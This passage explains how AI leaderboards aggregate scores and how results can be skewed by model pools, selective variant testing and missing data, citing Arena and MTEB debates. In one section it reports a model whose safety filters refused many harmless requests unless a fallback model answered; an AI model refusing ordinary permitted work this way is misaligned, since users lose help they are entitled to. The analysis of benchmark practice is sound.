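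Better support comes from Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov (2026), who have no competing model. Their paper, *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks, Languages*, ranked the models in a 26 December 2025 snapshot of the same benchmark under 15 schemes. Each scheme combined one of five ways of aggregating scores, including a weighted average and methods that compare models in pairs, with one of three ways of weighting the datasets. For each of five languages, the researchers then counted the task types in which each model stayed in the top ten.

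Llama-embed-nemotron-8b was among the most consistent models in all five languages, while Qwen3-Embedding-8B was among them only in Hindi. In the other four languages, Qwen3-Embedding-8B ranked in the top ten for four or five task types, compared with six or seven for the most consistent models. Borda count is therefore not the only evidence of the Nvidia model's breadth. However, the study included only open models with no known training on the datasets, so it excluded Gemini.

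### How a new model can reverse two others

A model's Borda total counts the models it beats, so adding a model to the leaderboard can change the existing models' totals and even the order of two of them.

Suppose A beats B on three tasks out of five. With only these two models in the table, A leads by 3 points to 2. Now add C, which always places just below B:

| Tasks | Order | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
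| 1, 2 and 3 | A, B, C | 2 each | 1 each | 0 |
| 4 and 5 | B, C, A | 0 | 2 each | 1 each |
| **Total** | | **6** | **7** | **2** |

B now leads A by 7 points to 6, though neither model's task scores have changed. Adding C gives B a point on all five tasks but gives A a point on only three. If the models were ranked by mean score, adding C would not change the order of A and B.

C is a realistic example. Developers often release a model in several sizes, and a smaller version may do slightly worse than a larger one on almost everything. Three sizes of Qwen3-Embedding were in the top five in October 2025. Developers need not be trying to manipulate the ranking, since customers want small models as well as large ones, but each additional size still adds to the count.

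A new model gives each existing model at most one vote per task, so across 131 tasks it can change the gap between two existing models by at most 131 votes. No single new model could have overturned Llama-embed-nemotron-8b's 205-vote lead over Gemini. But Gemini led Qwen3-Embedding-8B by only 4 votes, so adding a model that Qwen3-Embedding-8B beat on five more tasks than Gemini did would have swapped second and third place.

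The comparison pool also matters when a paper prints only part of a leaderboard. *EmbeddingGemma* (2025), which introduced the first version of Google's small embedding model, compares it with other models under 500 million parameters on MTEB(eng, v2). Two of them, mxbai-embed-large-v1 and GIST-Embedding-v0, are ranked 27th and 33rd among models of all sizes, most of which the table omits. Recalculating the Borda count among the small models alone would give new numbers and could change the order.

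Filters on the live site raise the same problem. In *Refactor split create_tables into static Benchmark methods*, q275343119 (2025), a contributor to MTEB's code, explained that the site first applies filters such as task type and domain to the results, then builds its table from what remains. A rank from a filtered view may rest on different tasks from the rank on the front page. Anyone quoting a Borda rank should give the benchmark version, the date and any filters. For a mean, the benchmark version is enough, because other people's submissions cannot change the mean.

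### Mean win rate

HELM, Stanford's test of language models, made a close relative of Borda count popular. A model's win rate on a task is the share of the other models that it beats there, and its mean win rate is the average over all tasks. If there are *N* tasks and *M* models, and no ties,

mean win rate = Borda points / (*N* × (*M* − 1)).

*N* and *M* − 1 are the same for every model, so dividing by them cannot change the order. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) notes this equivalence, which requires that no two models tie on a task. In the example above, A's mean win rate is 6/10 = 0.6, B's is 7/10 = 0.7 and C's is 2/10 = 0.2.

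Ties can make the Borda count and the win rate rank models differently. A model with three wins and no ties gets 3 Borda points, while a model with two wins and three ties gets 3.5, because each tie is worth half a point. But the first model ranks higher by win rate if the operator counts only outright wins.

The main advantage of a mean win rate is that it is easier to read than a point total. In the twelve-model table, multilingual-e5-large-instruct wins with 1,375 points, which corresponds to a mean win rate of 0.86. This means that it beats 86% of the other models on the average task. Multilingual-mpnet-base has a mean win rate of 0.48, and multilingual-e5-small has 0.45.

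A mean win rate depends on the pool of models as much as a Borda total does, although a percentage looks like a property of the model alone. B's mean win rate was 0.4 when A was its only rival, and it rose to 0.7 when C was added. Mean win rates are therefore not comparable between different tables, or between versions of the same table a year apart.

### Bradley–Terry ratings

On a leaderboard that collects votes, a raw share of contests won would be unfair, since one model may have met mostly weak opponents and another mostly strong ones. The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this by giving each model *i* a strength θ*ᵢ* and assuming that

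P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ*ᵢ* − θ*ⱼ*)).

Equal strengths give a probability of one half. The operator's software then searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable.

Suppose A wins 75% of its contests with B, and B wins two-thirds of its contests with C. The odds of A beating B are 3 to 1, so the gap between their strengths is ln 3 = 1.10. The odds of B beating C are 2 to 1, a gap of ln 2 = 0.69. If A and C have never met, the gap between them is the sum, 1.79. This is equivalent to multiplying the odds, 3 × 2, to get 6 to 1, so the formula predicts that A will win 86% of the time.

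Operators usually rescale the strengths to larger numbers, but they don't all use the same scale, so readers need to know the scale to interpret a gap in rating points. *DashArena* (Wang and Deng, 2026) ranks AI models by how well they build interactive data dashboards, and reports a model with strength θ as 1000 + 400θ. On that scale, a lead of 100 points means a 56% chance of winning. On the traditional Elo scale from chess, where the chance is 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)), the same lead means a 64% chance.

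DashArena also shows when a Bradley–Terry model adds little to a simple win rate. Seven language models and a set of human-made dashboards competed on 120 tasks, with an AI judge choosing the better of two dashboards. Pairing all the competitors once on every task would have produced 3,360 comparisons, and Wang and Deng had 3,325 after exclusions. Because the schedule was nearly complete, all the competitors faced about the same opposition, and the average win rate gave a ranking consistent with the Bradley–Terry one. On a site where visitors vote on whichever pair comes up, the schedule is uneven, so adjusting for the strength of opponents matters more.

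Bradley–Terry ratings also depend on which competitors are in the pool. If the five tasks in the A, B and C example were five rounds of votes with the same winners, the best-fitting strengths would give B a 58% chance of beating A, even though A won three of their five contests. This is because the model assigns each competitor only one strength, and B's unbeaten record against C raises B's strength. For the same reason, the model cannot represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A.

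Ratings are uncertain, so an operator has to decide when a higher rating earns a higher rank. In 2024, Chatbot Arena set a model's rank at one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lay entirely above its own. If three models have intervals of 1494–1506, 1487–1497 and 1475–1485, the first two overlap, so both models rank first. Both intervals lie entirely above the third, so that model ranks third. Several models can share first place under this rule, so a reader who sees "joint first" may want to check how many others share it.

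### What Arrow's theorem rules out

It is natural to ask for a voting rule without the pool problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that none exists, unless one gives up something else. For three or more models, no rule based only on each task's ordering can meet all of these conditions:

- It always produces a full ranking without circles, whatever the orderings on the tasks.
- If A beats B on every task, A ranks above B.
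- The order of A and B depends only on how each task orders A and B, and not on any third model.
- No single task decides the whole ranking by itself.

Borda count breaks the third condition, as the example showed. Ranking one model above another whenever it wins on more tasks satisfies the third condition but can break the first. If three models finish in the order A, B, C on one task, B, C, A on a second, and C, A, B on a third, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two tasks to one, so no model ranks first.

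The theorem doesn't apply to means because they use the sizes of the scores. Gordienko and colleagues call such rules cardinal, and call rules that use only the order of the scores ordinal. Two models' means never depend on a third model. But rescaling one task's metric to double the spread of its scores could change the order of the means, while the Borda totals would stay the same. Z-scores remove that dependence on scale, but they make the comparison between two models depend on the other models in the pool again.

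Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, in *VOTE'N'RANK*, measured how often the pool problem arises in practice. They used the leaderboards of two older language-understanding benchmarks, GLUE (30 systems) and its harder successor SuperGLUE (22 systems). Starting with two randomly chosen systems, they added the others one at a time and counted how often a new system changed the order of the existing ones. They repeated the experiment 50 times.

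| Rule | Average reorderings, GLUE | Average reorderings, SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0 | 0 |
| Copeland | 2.76 | 0.90 |
| Minimax | 2.94 | 1.14 |
| Plurality | 5.26 | 1.98 |
| Borda | 7.96 | 5.38 |
| Dowdall | 9.10 | 4.24 |

Across 28 additions to GLUE and 20 to SuperGLUE, more than a quarter of the new models changed the existing order in the Borda ranking. That share includes early additions, made when the table was small. Adding one model to a pool of hundreds should matter less, except where totals are nearly equal.

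The pool's effect on the ranking also depends on the tasks. If model A beats model B on every task, A also beats every model that B beats, so adding a model cannot put B ahead under Borda count. A new model can reverse their order only if each beats the other on at least one task. Gordienko and colleagues report that Zhang and Hardt used Arrow's theorem in 2024 to illustrate a trade-off of this kind between a benchmark's diversity and its sensitivity to changes that should not matter. If all of a benchmark's tasks rank the models the same way, its overall ranking is very stable, but most of the tasks are redundant.

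MTEB's designers made its set of tasks more diverse by deleting those whose results they could predict from the others. This should make the Borda ranking more sensitive to which models are included.

### Voting rules against means

Enevoldsen and colleagues justify Borda count by saying it has proved more robust for comparing language systems. They cite *What Are the Best Systems?* (Colombo and colleagues, 2022), which treats tasks as voters. Rofin and colleagues make the broader case for voting. Averaging treats all metrics as alike and lets a high score on one task make up for a poor score on another, which a user may not want. It can also put a system first because of a few outlying tasks.

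They propose eight rules, most of them from the study of elections. Applied to the A, B and C example, the rules do not all choose the same winner:

| Rule | Who wins | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | The model with the most first places | A (3 to 2) |
| Borda | The model with the most points for models beaten | B (7 to 6) |
| Dowdall | The model with the most points, at 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third | A (3.67 to 3.5) |
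| Threshold | The model with the fewest last places | B (0 to 2) |
| Baldwin | The survivor after repeatedly removing the model with the lowest Borda total | A |
| Condorcet | The model that beats every other on more tasks than it loses | A |
| Copeland | The model with the most rivals beaten in this way, minus those it loses to | A |
| Minimax | The model whose worst defeat by any rival is smallest | A |

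Plurality suits someone who wants the best model for each job, and Threshold suits someone who wants to avoid bad failures. Rofin and colleagues recommend Borda or Dowdall when every position in the table matters. They recommend the last four rules for finding a model that beats every other model head to head.

On real leaderboards, the rules mostly put the same systems at the top but ordered the rest differently. On GLUE, Borda count and the arithmetic mean gave the same top seven systems. Over the whole list, the Kendall correlation between their rankings was only 0.41, where 1 means identical orders and around 0 means unrelated ones. Even the arithmetic and geometric means, which both average the same scores, had a correlation of only 0.56, so many of the systems were probably so close that almost any change of method would have reshuffled them.

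The human baseline, the scores of people who took the same tests, rose by as many as 13 places on GLUE because people had the best results on several tasks. On SuperGLUE, Copeland, Plurality and Dowdall ranked humans first, but Borda did not. Whether machines had overtaken people on these benchmarks therefore depended partly on the aggregation rule.

Voting rules can also combine measurements that have no common unit. Rofin and colleagues ranked seven small language models on accuracy, compute use and social bias. When only accuracy counted, DeBERTa came first. ALBERT came first when they used Borda count to rank the models within each group of criteria, then again to combine the three rankings, with slightly more weight on accuracy. The same two-step procedure would let MTEB weight its task types equally without averaging any scores.

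On the embedding leaderboard, the choice of rule matters more for some task types than for others. Gjorgjevikj and colleagues compared their 15 rankings with the leaderboard's own and found correlations of 0.93 to 0.97 for classification, 0.50 to 0.92 for retrieval, and 0.45 to 0.72 for English clustering. Part of the gap comes not from the aggregation rule but from their dropping datasets that closely track one another.

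The ranking scheme PROMETHEE II can act as a compromise between counting votes and averaging scores. It compares models in pairs on each dataset. In its "usual" form, any win earns full credit, as in Borda count. In its "Gaussian" form, the credit grows with the size of the lead and levels off, so a tiny lead earns almost nothing and a huge one cannot dominate the total. The Gaussian form requires an extra setting that defines how big a lead must be to count as large.

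None of these comparisons can show that one ranking is right, because there is no correct ranking to check against, a limitation Rofin and colleagues acknowledge in their own work. In this literature, "robust" means only that a ranking holds steady under some change, and which change matters depends on the reader. Borda count is less affected by outlying scores and mismatched metrics, while the mean is less affected by changes in the pool of models. Gordienko and colleagues found that reaching first place by training on test data was hardest under mean win rate.

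The size of a lead also matters. If an engineer is choosing a retrieval model and all the tasks use nDCG@10, differences in scale are barely a problem, so there is little reason to discard a ten-point difference on one dataset by converting scores to ranks. HAKARI-Bench nevertheless sorts its retrieval results by Borda score by default. Borda count is easier to justify as the default order for MTEB, which mixes metrics. The means should still appear beside it, because ranks don't show whether first and second place are 0.1 points apart or 5.

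### Missing results

Every rule so far assumes that each model has a score on each task, but some scores are often missing. In *incomplete evaluation results*, a user called yin2024 asked why models from about 90th place down had no average in the retrieval tab of the older MTEB leaderboard. The maintainers replied that some developers had submitted incomplete results, and that other models, such as OpenAI's first ada embedding models, had been too expensive for them to run.

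Some models had blank averages because an older line of the site's code, visible in a change by Enevoldsen, did not skip missing values when computing the average. A model missing a score for even one task therefore had no average, and the site sorted it to the bottom.

That is harsh, but averaging only the available scores would be worse, because a developer could raise a model's average by leaving out a hard dataset. In the English comparison from June 2025, Seed1.5-Embedding averaged 68.56 over seven task types. Without the single summarization dataset, its average over the other six would have been 73.91. Filling each gap with a typical score for that task is milder, but it favors models that would have done badly.

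Borda count has no natural way to handle missing results either. An operator can treat a missing result as last place, average the points over the tasks that a model did complete, or leave incomplete models out. Treating it as last place can sharply lower a model's rank in a large pool. Llama-embed-nemotron-8b earned about 302 votes per task in October 2025 and led by 205 votes overall, so a single missing result would have dropped it from first to third. Averaging the points gives developers a reason to skip tasks on which their models are weak. Leaving incomplete models out changes the pool in which the remaining models are ranked.

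According to Rofin and colleagues, Borda count and the means cannot handle missing scores unless someone fills them in. Copeland, Minimax and Condorcet handle gaps better because they compare each pair of models on the tasks both have completed. On VALUE, a benchmark of video and language tasks, humans ranked first under all three rules even though they had scores for only six of the eleven tasks. They might have lost on the other five. When Rofin and colleagues deleted scores at random, the top seven changed less under Copeland than under the mean on GLUE and SuperGLUE. On VALUE, Copeland and the mean were about equally stable, and Minimax was the least stable.

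A Bradley–Terry fit doesn't need a complete grid of results, because it uses only the comparisons that were made. For fixed tasks, the cleanest way to avoid missing scores is to run every model on every task. HAKARI-Bench keeps its datasets small enough to do this, so its aggregation rule has no gaps to fill. On other leaderboards, blank cells in a model's row may explain a surprisingly low rank or high average, so it is worth checking for them before drawing a conclusion about the model.

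## Checking which results were submitted and how they were produced

Before comparing two scores, a reader should find out who ran the tests and who decided which results to publish. Practice differs between the main leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Who produces the results | Who decides what appears |
|---|---|---|
| MTEB | Often the model's developer, sometimes another contributor | The submitter chooses what to send, and reviewers can question it |
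| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | The firm itself | The firm |
| Arena | Visitors vote, and Arena calculates the ratings | The developer chooses which tested model to release, and Arena lists only released models |

A model's developer usually knows how to set it up properly, but benefits from a good score and can keep poor runs private. An outside tester is more neutral but may set up the model wrongly.

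### MTEB's reviewed results

The MTEB leaderboard used to take its scores from model cards, the Hugging Face pages where developers describe their models. By mid-2025 the maintainers had replaced these self-reported scores with a central results repository. Submitters now propose changes to the repository, and maintainers and other users can inspect them and question anything odd. According to *Maintaining MTEB*, every model also needs a reference implementation, code that runs the model as its developer intended. The results record which versions of the software, datasets and model produced them.

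The maintainers call these results "verified", but reviewing a submission is different from rerunning the evaluation. For a model available only through a company's API (its online interface for programs), even a rerun can check the result only if the company still serves the same version.

Review also can't reveal results that nobody submitted. A team could train twenty versions of an embedding model, run them all on MTEB's public tasks and submit only the best. Every number in the submission would be reproducible, but readers would not know about the other nineteen versions.

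### Why reruns gave different scores

During the move, the maintainers had trouble reproducing the reported scores of several models. The causes they list are mostly differences in how the models expect their input:

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Prefixes | E5 models expect "query:" before each query and "passage:" before each document. |
| Prompts that vary by task type | Nomic's models use different prompts for different kinds of task. |
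| Where the prompt goes | In retrieval, E5-mistral adds prompts to queries and documents, and NV-Embed only to queries. |
| Normalization | Nomic's ModernBERT model does not scale its vectors to length 1. |
| Extra settings | Jina-embeddings-v3 has a task setting that loads additional weights. |
| Extra encoding stages | CDE encodes texts in more than one stage. |

The toy search engine from the first section shows why normalization matters. Its shortcut of multiplying vectors works only if they all have length 1. If the model gave the sales report the vector (1.5, 0) instead of (1, 0), the direction would be the same, so its cosine similarity to the query would still be 0.80. But the product would rise to 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.20, above the repair guide's 0.96, and the engine would return the wrong document first.

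A failed reproduction is weak evidence that a developer exaggerated. BGE, a family of open embedding models, did much worse in MTEB's reruns than its developers had reported. Once the maintainers added support for prefixes, they could reproduce the reported performance. An engineer who leaves out the prefix when using such a model may get the lower performance too.

Randomness and software updates can also change a score. MTEB's clustering and classification procedures start from random values, so the maintainers fix the random seed to make every run start from the same ones. They also acknowledge that some minor releases of the package have broken compatibility.

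### The Leaderboard Illusion

Arena calculates its own ratings, but developers can choose which models to release after seeing their scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined this practice using records of 2 million battles, Arena's term for contests between two models. The data covered 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they write that the study grew out of their experience submitting models.

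Arena lets developers test unreleased models under anonymous labels. To find out who was doing this, researchers collected 5,800 random battles from January to March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 variants to Meta, all tested in March before the release of its Llama 4 models, and 10 to Google. Arena's separate leaderboard for image understanding had another 16 from Meta, for a total of 43. They found none from academic labs. A model can be wrong about its maker, and the period led up to a Meta launch, so these counts don't show that Meta always tested more than its rivals.

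The Meta model listed on Arena also differed from the one the public could download. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena said Meta should have made clearer that "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" was a version customized for human preference. Arena then added the downloadable version to its leaderboard.

#### Unequal access to votes and prompts

When a model takes part in a battle through its developer's API, the developer receives the visitor's prompt. Singh and colleagues used each provider's share of battles to estimate its share of this data. OpenAI had 20.4% and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models together had 8.9%. The highest daily share of battles for a single model from Google or OpenAI was 34%, compared with 3.3% for one from Reka, a smaller company.

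Old prompts are useful because visitors submit some of them again. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January 2025.

To estimate how much such data could help, the researchers trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training data from Arena battles. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, and an AI judge compared its answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

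| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly. The experiment shows that training on Arena data can greatly improve results on similar prompts, at least with an AI judge, but not that any company trained its models this way.

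#### Models that stopped receiving votes

Arena officially listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found 205 that it had almost stopped showing to visitors without saying so. This happened to 80% of proprietary models, 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source ones.

Removing models can distort Bradley–Terry ratings if users' prompts change over time, as they did on Arena. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% of all prompts in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A removed model is still rated on its results from older prompts, which may not reflect how it would perform on newer ones.

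The researchers simulated removing a model from a leaderboard, using four models and two kinds of prompt. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on one kind but only 20% on the other. The prompts shifted from mostly the first kind to mostly the second, and removing D halfway through changed the final order of the models. In another simulation, with seven models, the ratings put four in the wrong places when only a few pairs had been compared directly. These small simulations show that removals can distort a ranking, but they don't measure how much the real leaderboard's ranking changed.

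### Publishing the best of N

Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good variants and publishes the highest rating. Each rating is the variant's true strength plus a random error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, each variant has a 2.5% chance of scoring at least 1.96 standard errors too high. The chance that at least one of the 27 does so is 1 − 0.975²⁷, or about 50%. On average, the published rating is 2.0 standard errors above the variant's true strength.

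The standard error of a model's rating depends on the number of votes. Against evenly matched opponents whose ratings are accurately known, a model's share of wins over *n* votes has a standard error of 0.5/√*n*. Near a 50% win rate, one point on the traditional Elo scale changes the chance of winning by 0.00144. The rating therefore has a standard error of about 347/√*n* points, which is 11 points for 1,000 votes and 6.3 for 3,000. The table shows the average inflation from choosing the best of several identical variants.

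| Variants tested | In standard errors | With 1,000 votes each | With 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 13 | 7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

The inflation grows slowly with the number of variants. Going from 2 variants to 10 adds about one standard error, and going from 10 to 50 adds only 0.7.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of about 21 points, and four other models ranked between them. If the margins are 95% intervals, each rating has a standard error of about 11 points, and two identical copies should differ by about 12 points on average. A difference of 17 points is therefore unremarkable, but it was enough to move the model several places.

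#### When the variants really differ

Variants of a model are rarely identical, since developers try different training data and settings. Let τ be the standard deviation of the variants' true strengths and σ the standard error of their ratings. If both follow normal distributions, the best of 27 ratings will be, on average, about

2.0 × √(τ² + σ²)

points above the average variant. Luck accounts for a share σ²/(τ² + σ²) of that lead, and the rest is real. With 3,000 votes each (σ = 6.3) and true strengths that vary by τ = 20, the winner's lead would be about 42 points, of which 38 would be real and only 4 due to luck.

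This distinction explains much of the disagreement over how large the effect is. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants and report a gain from testing of about 100 points with 10 variants in one place and about 50 points with 20 in another. By the formula above, the ratings would need standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points to produce these gains. Chance alone would not produce that much variation with 3,000 votes, so most of the gain in such a simulation comes from real differences between the variants.

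*Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical reply, objects that the simulation mixes real differences with chance. It argues that choosing a model that really is better is fine, since a benchmark should help developers do that. When Arena simulated identical variants, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, close to the 14 in the table.

Arena is right that the published rating may describe the chosen variant fairly accurately, but the ranking compares one company's best of 27 attempts with another company's only attempt. Choosing the highest-rated variant also favours those that suit Arena's voters, who may prefer a certain style or length of answer. Cohere's second experiment shows how much the choice can matter. Two versions of Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for release, received ratings of 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The 38-point gap is about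 twice its standard error, so it is probably at least partly real.

Nobody outside Meta and Arena knows the ratings of Meta's unpublished variants, so it's impossible to calculate how much Meta gained.

New votes gradually remove the part due to luck. If a variant's rating is 13 points too high after 3,000 votes, another 3,000 will halve the error on average, and another 27,000 instead would reduce it to about 1 point. Discarding the votes from before the release would remove the error immediately. Neither method would remove the advantage of having had more variants to choose from.

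### Arena's reply and later policy

Arena published a point-by-point reply in spring 2025. Some of the disagreement came from definitions. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and gave its own figure of 40.9%, but the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the open-weight models in the published paper brings the total to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

Arena also denied giving large companies special treatment. It said any developer could test as many variants as its system had room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. That was two to three times as many as for companies such as xAI and OpenAI. Its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, but Arena promised to add an explicit statement that everyone could test multiple variants, which suggests that the earlier wording had left this unclear. A later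 version of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* says so directly. (LMArena is an earlier name for Arena.)

The training experiment's 112% gain was measured on ArenaHard, which uses an AI judge and a fixed set of questions. Arena pointed out that this does not imply the same gain with human voters. The objection is fair, though Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard's results correlate closely with Arena's.

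In its first public response, Arena stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, replied that this did not address the main problem, which is that a company can choose which model to release after seeing the scores. He wanted a footnote beside each top model giving the number of variants tested and their scores.

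The table compares the five proposals by Singh and colleagues with *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the Arena policy in force in October 2026.

| Proposal | Arena's policy in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every variant's score permanently | Developers see results for unreleased models privately and can withdraw those models. |
| Set a public limit, such as three variants at a time | Developers can test several variants, subject to capacity. |
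| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Arena can retire a model if, for example, a newer version exists. |
| Show visitors the pairs whose results are most uncertain | Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with some adjustments. |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list of models retired from battles. |

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in July 2025 Arena also began giving less weight to common kinds of battles, to correct for differences in how often models appear. This widened the confidence intervals and produced more ties. Weighting can't, however, supply votes on new prompts for a model that has left Arena.

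In September 2025 Arena added a "preliminary" tag for models that it had tested anonymously before release. The tag stays until the model has enough new votes. Arena had originally planned to apply the tag only when a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, and to remove it after 2,000 new votes. The tag now applies regardless of how many models a developer tested, but the policy no longer includes a specific vote threshold.

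If a model gets a score before its public release, the developer must now confirm in writing that the scored and released versions are identical. Arena removes the model if they turn out to differ. This addresses the Llama 4 problem, but readers still can't see how many variants a company tried.

### Reasoning effort, tools and hosting

Two leaderboard entries with the same model name may come from runs with different settings. Many language models have an effort setting that controls how much reasoning they do before answering. In autumn 2026, Arena added Claude Opus 5.5 to its web development leaderboard at "max" effort, its text leaderboard at "high" and its search leaderboard at "medium".

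Running a model at higher effort also costs more. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gave that model a score of 65, the highest of 74 scores. The model produced 275 million output tokens on the index, compared with a median of 72.8 million. Each task took an average of 44 minutes and cost $26.54. A cheaper model run at low effort might look much worse in comparison, even if it would be competitive on the same budget.

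Tools can change the result as much as the model does. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* allows tools on six of the nine tests in its index but not on HLE-Diamond, AA-Omniscience or GDP.pdf. If a developer reports a score on one of these three tests with web search on, it isn't comparable with Artificial Analysis' score. For coding agents, the result also depends on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. Arena's coding leaderboard has separate entries for GPT-5.6 Sol with and without OpenAI's Codex harness.

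The service that hosts a model can also matter. Arena had scored two image models from the Cosmos3 family through an outside hosting service, and in August 2026 it replaced those scores with ones from the models' own service.

*Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena's policy dated 30 April, let developers choose the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The October version no longer mentions this option.

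### Services that pass questions to another model

Some products send a request to a different model from the one the user selected. Evaluators disagreed about how to score such a product in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Its safety filters flagged some requests, including many harmless ones. The API refused flagged requests unless the evaluator turned on a fallback that sent them to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

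According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, some evaluators ran a "pure" evaluation, which tried to measure Fable 5 without help from Opus 4.8. Others ran a "practical" one, which covered the service as customers would use it, including refusals and fallbacks. Artificial Analysis (2026) took the practical approach. On launch day, 9 June, it reported a score of 64.9 for Fable 5 and stated that it had used maximum effort with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. This score was about 5 points higher than that of GPT-5.5, the best model from another company.

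The fallback rate varied by test. The Decoder reported about 8% on the tasks in the Artificial Analysis index and 9% on Humanity's Last Exam. Artificial Analysis (2026) found 2% on GDPval-AA, a test of office work. Anthropic reported a fallback in under 5% of sessions, but that figure describes ordinary use, which includes fewer hard science questions than the index.

The size of Fable 5's lead could have depended on the scoring method. If Opus 4.8 earned 60% of the available credit on the 8% of tasks it took over, and those tasks had average weight, scoring them as failures would have lowered Fable 5's total by 0.08 × 60 = 4.8 points, nearly its whole lead over GPT-5.5. Leaving the flagged tasks out would avoid counting another model's answers, but Fable 5 would then be scored on a different set of tasks from its rivals.

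The problem is worse when Fable 5 is compared with a single open model. A practical score for Fable 5 includes the answers Opus 4.8 gives when Fable 5 refuses. An open model run alone has no second model to answer when it refuses, so its score includes only its own answers.

This comparison is reasonable for a buyer choosing between products, because the fallback is part of the service. It would be fairer still to let the open model have a fallback too, since its users could set one up. For a researcher asking which model is more capable, a practical score is misleading, but a pure score counts refusals as failures and so measures the safety filter as well as the model. The most informative report would give the score with and without the fallback, and the share of tasks affected. The label should at least mention the fallback, as in Artificial Analysis's listing for the November model, "Claude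 Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback)".

### What to record beside a score

Anyone quoting a leaderboard score should record:

- The date of the score and, for ratings from votes, the period they cover. Arena's ratings for Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards count only votes from 1 July 2026 onwards.
- The benchmark version, and the full software version if the score comes from a program such as MTEB's.
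- The exact model version, including whether it was a preview and whether the public can use the same one.
- The prompt, including any prefixes or system prompt.
- The settings, such as reasoning effort, tools, harness, host and fallback model.
- Who ran the test, who chose to publish the result and, if known, how many variants they tried.

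## Choosing the models to compare against

A report on a new embedding model usually compares it with about ten existing models, called baselines, and often takes all of them from the top of a leaderboard. For example, *LGAI-Embedding-Preview Technical Report* compares LG's model with ten "top-ranked models". This is reasonable because a leaderboard can have hundreds of rows, a paper has room for only a few, and most readers want to know whether the new model beats the best one available. Choosing top models also avoids claiming progress by beating weak baselines, which is an old fault in this kind of research.

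### The complaint about weak baselines

*Improvements that don't add up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) examined a decade of papers on text search. Dozens of experiments had reported improvements, often statistically significant ones, but there was little evidence that search had got better. *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, a workshop paper from the same team (Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues), helps explain the discrepancy. Researchers chose their own baselines, and many chose poor ones. Only three of 108 papers reported a standard search result better than the best automatic system in the original competition on the same documents. On one collection, the free search program Terrier beat all but four of the results published since its release in 2005.

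Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, found a similar problem in recommender systems, which suggest products or films to users. They could reproduce the results of seven of 18 neural methods from leading conferences. Properly tuned simple methods, such as recommending what similar users had liked, often beat six of the seven. On one dataset, a neural method had the right item among its top five suggestions 42% of the time, compared with 54% for recommending the most popular items to everyone. A follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), reproduced the results of 12 of 26 papers. Only one of the 12 methods was clearly better than the non-neural baselines, and only on one dataset.

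Weak baselines can spread from paper to paper. If researchers compare each new neural method only with earlier neural methods, every paper can report a gain even though all of these methods perform worse than a simpler method that none of the papers tested.

In *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines*, Lin (2018) tuned BM25, a decades-old search formula that ranks documents by the keywords they share with the query, and combined it with a standard method for adding related words to the query. The combination matched the best neural model in one recent paper, with an average precision of 0.297 for both, and beat the best in another by 0.299 to 0.272. Lin argued that a paper should include the top leaderboard entries, if only for context.

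Comparing a model against the top-ranked ones follows that advice but addresses only half of the complaint. The neural recommenders had failed to beat simple methods, and tables of top-ranked models usually omit those because they rarely rank near the top of a leaderboard.

### What a table of leaders leaves out

Small models can score close to much larger ones. Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B has a Mean (Task) of 70.70 on MTEB(eng, v2). In LG's table it would have ranked sixth of twelve, 0.02 points behind gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, which has about twelve times as many parameters, and ahead of four other models with about 7 billion parameters. A reader who sees only LG's table might conclude that a good score requires a large model.

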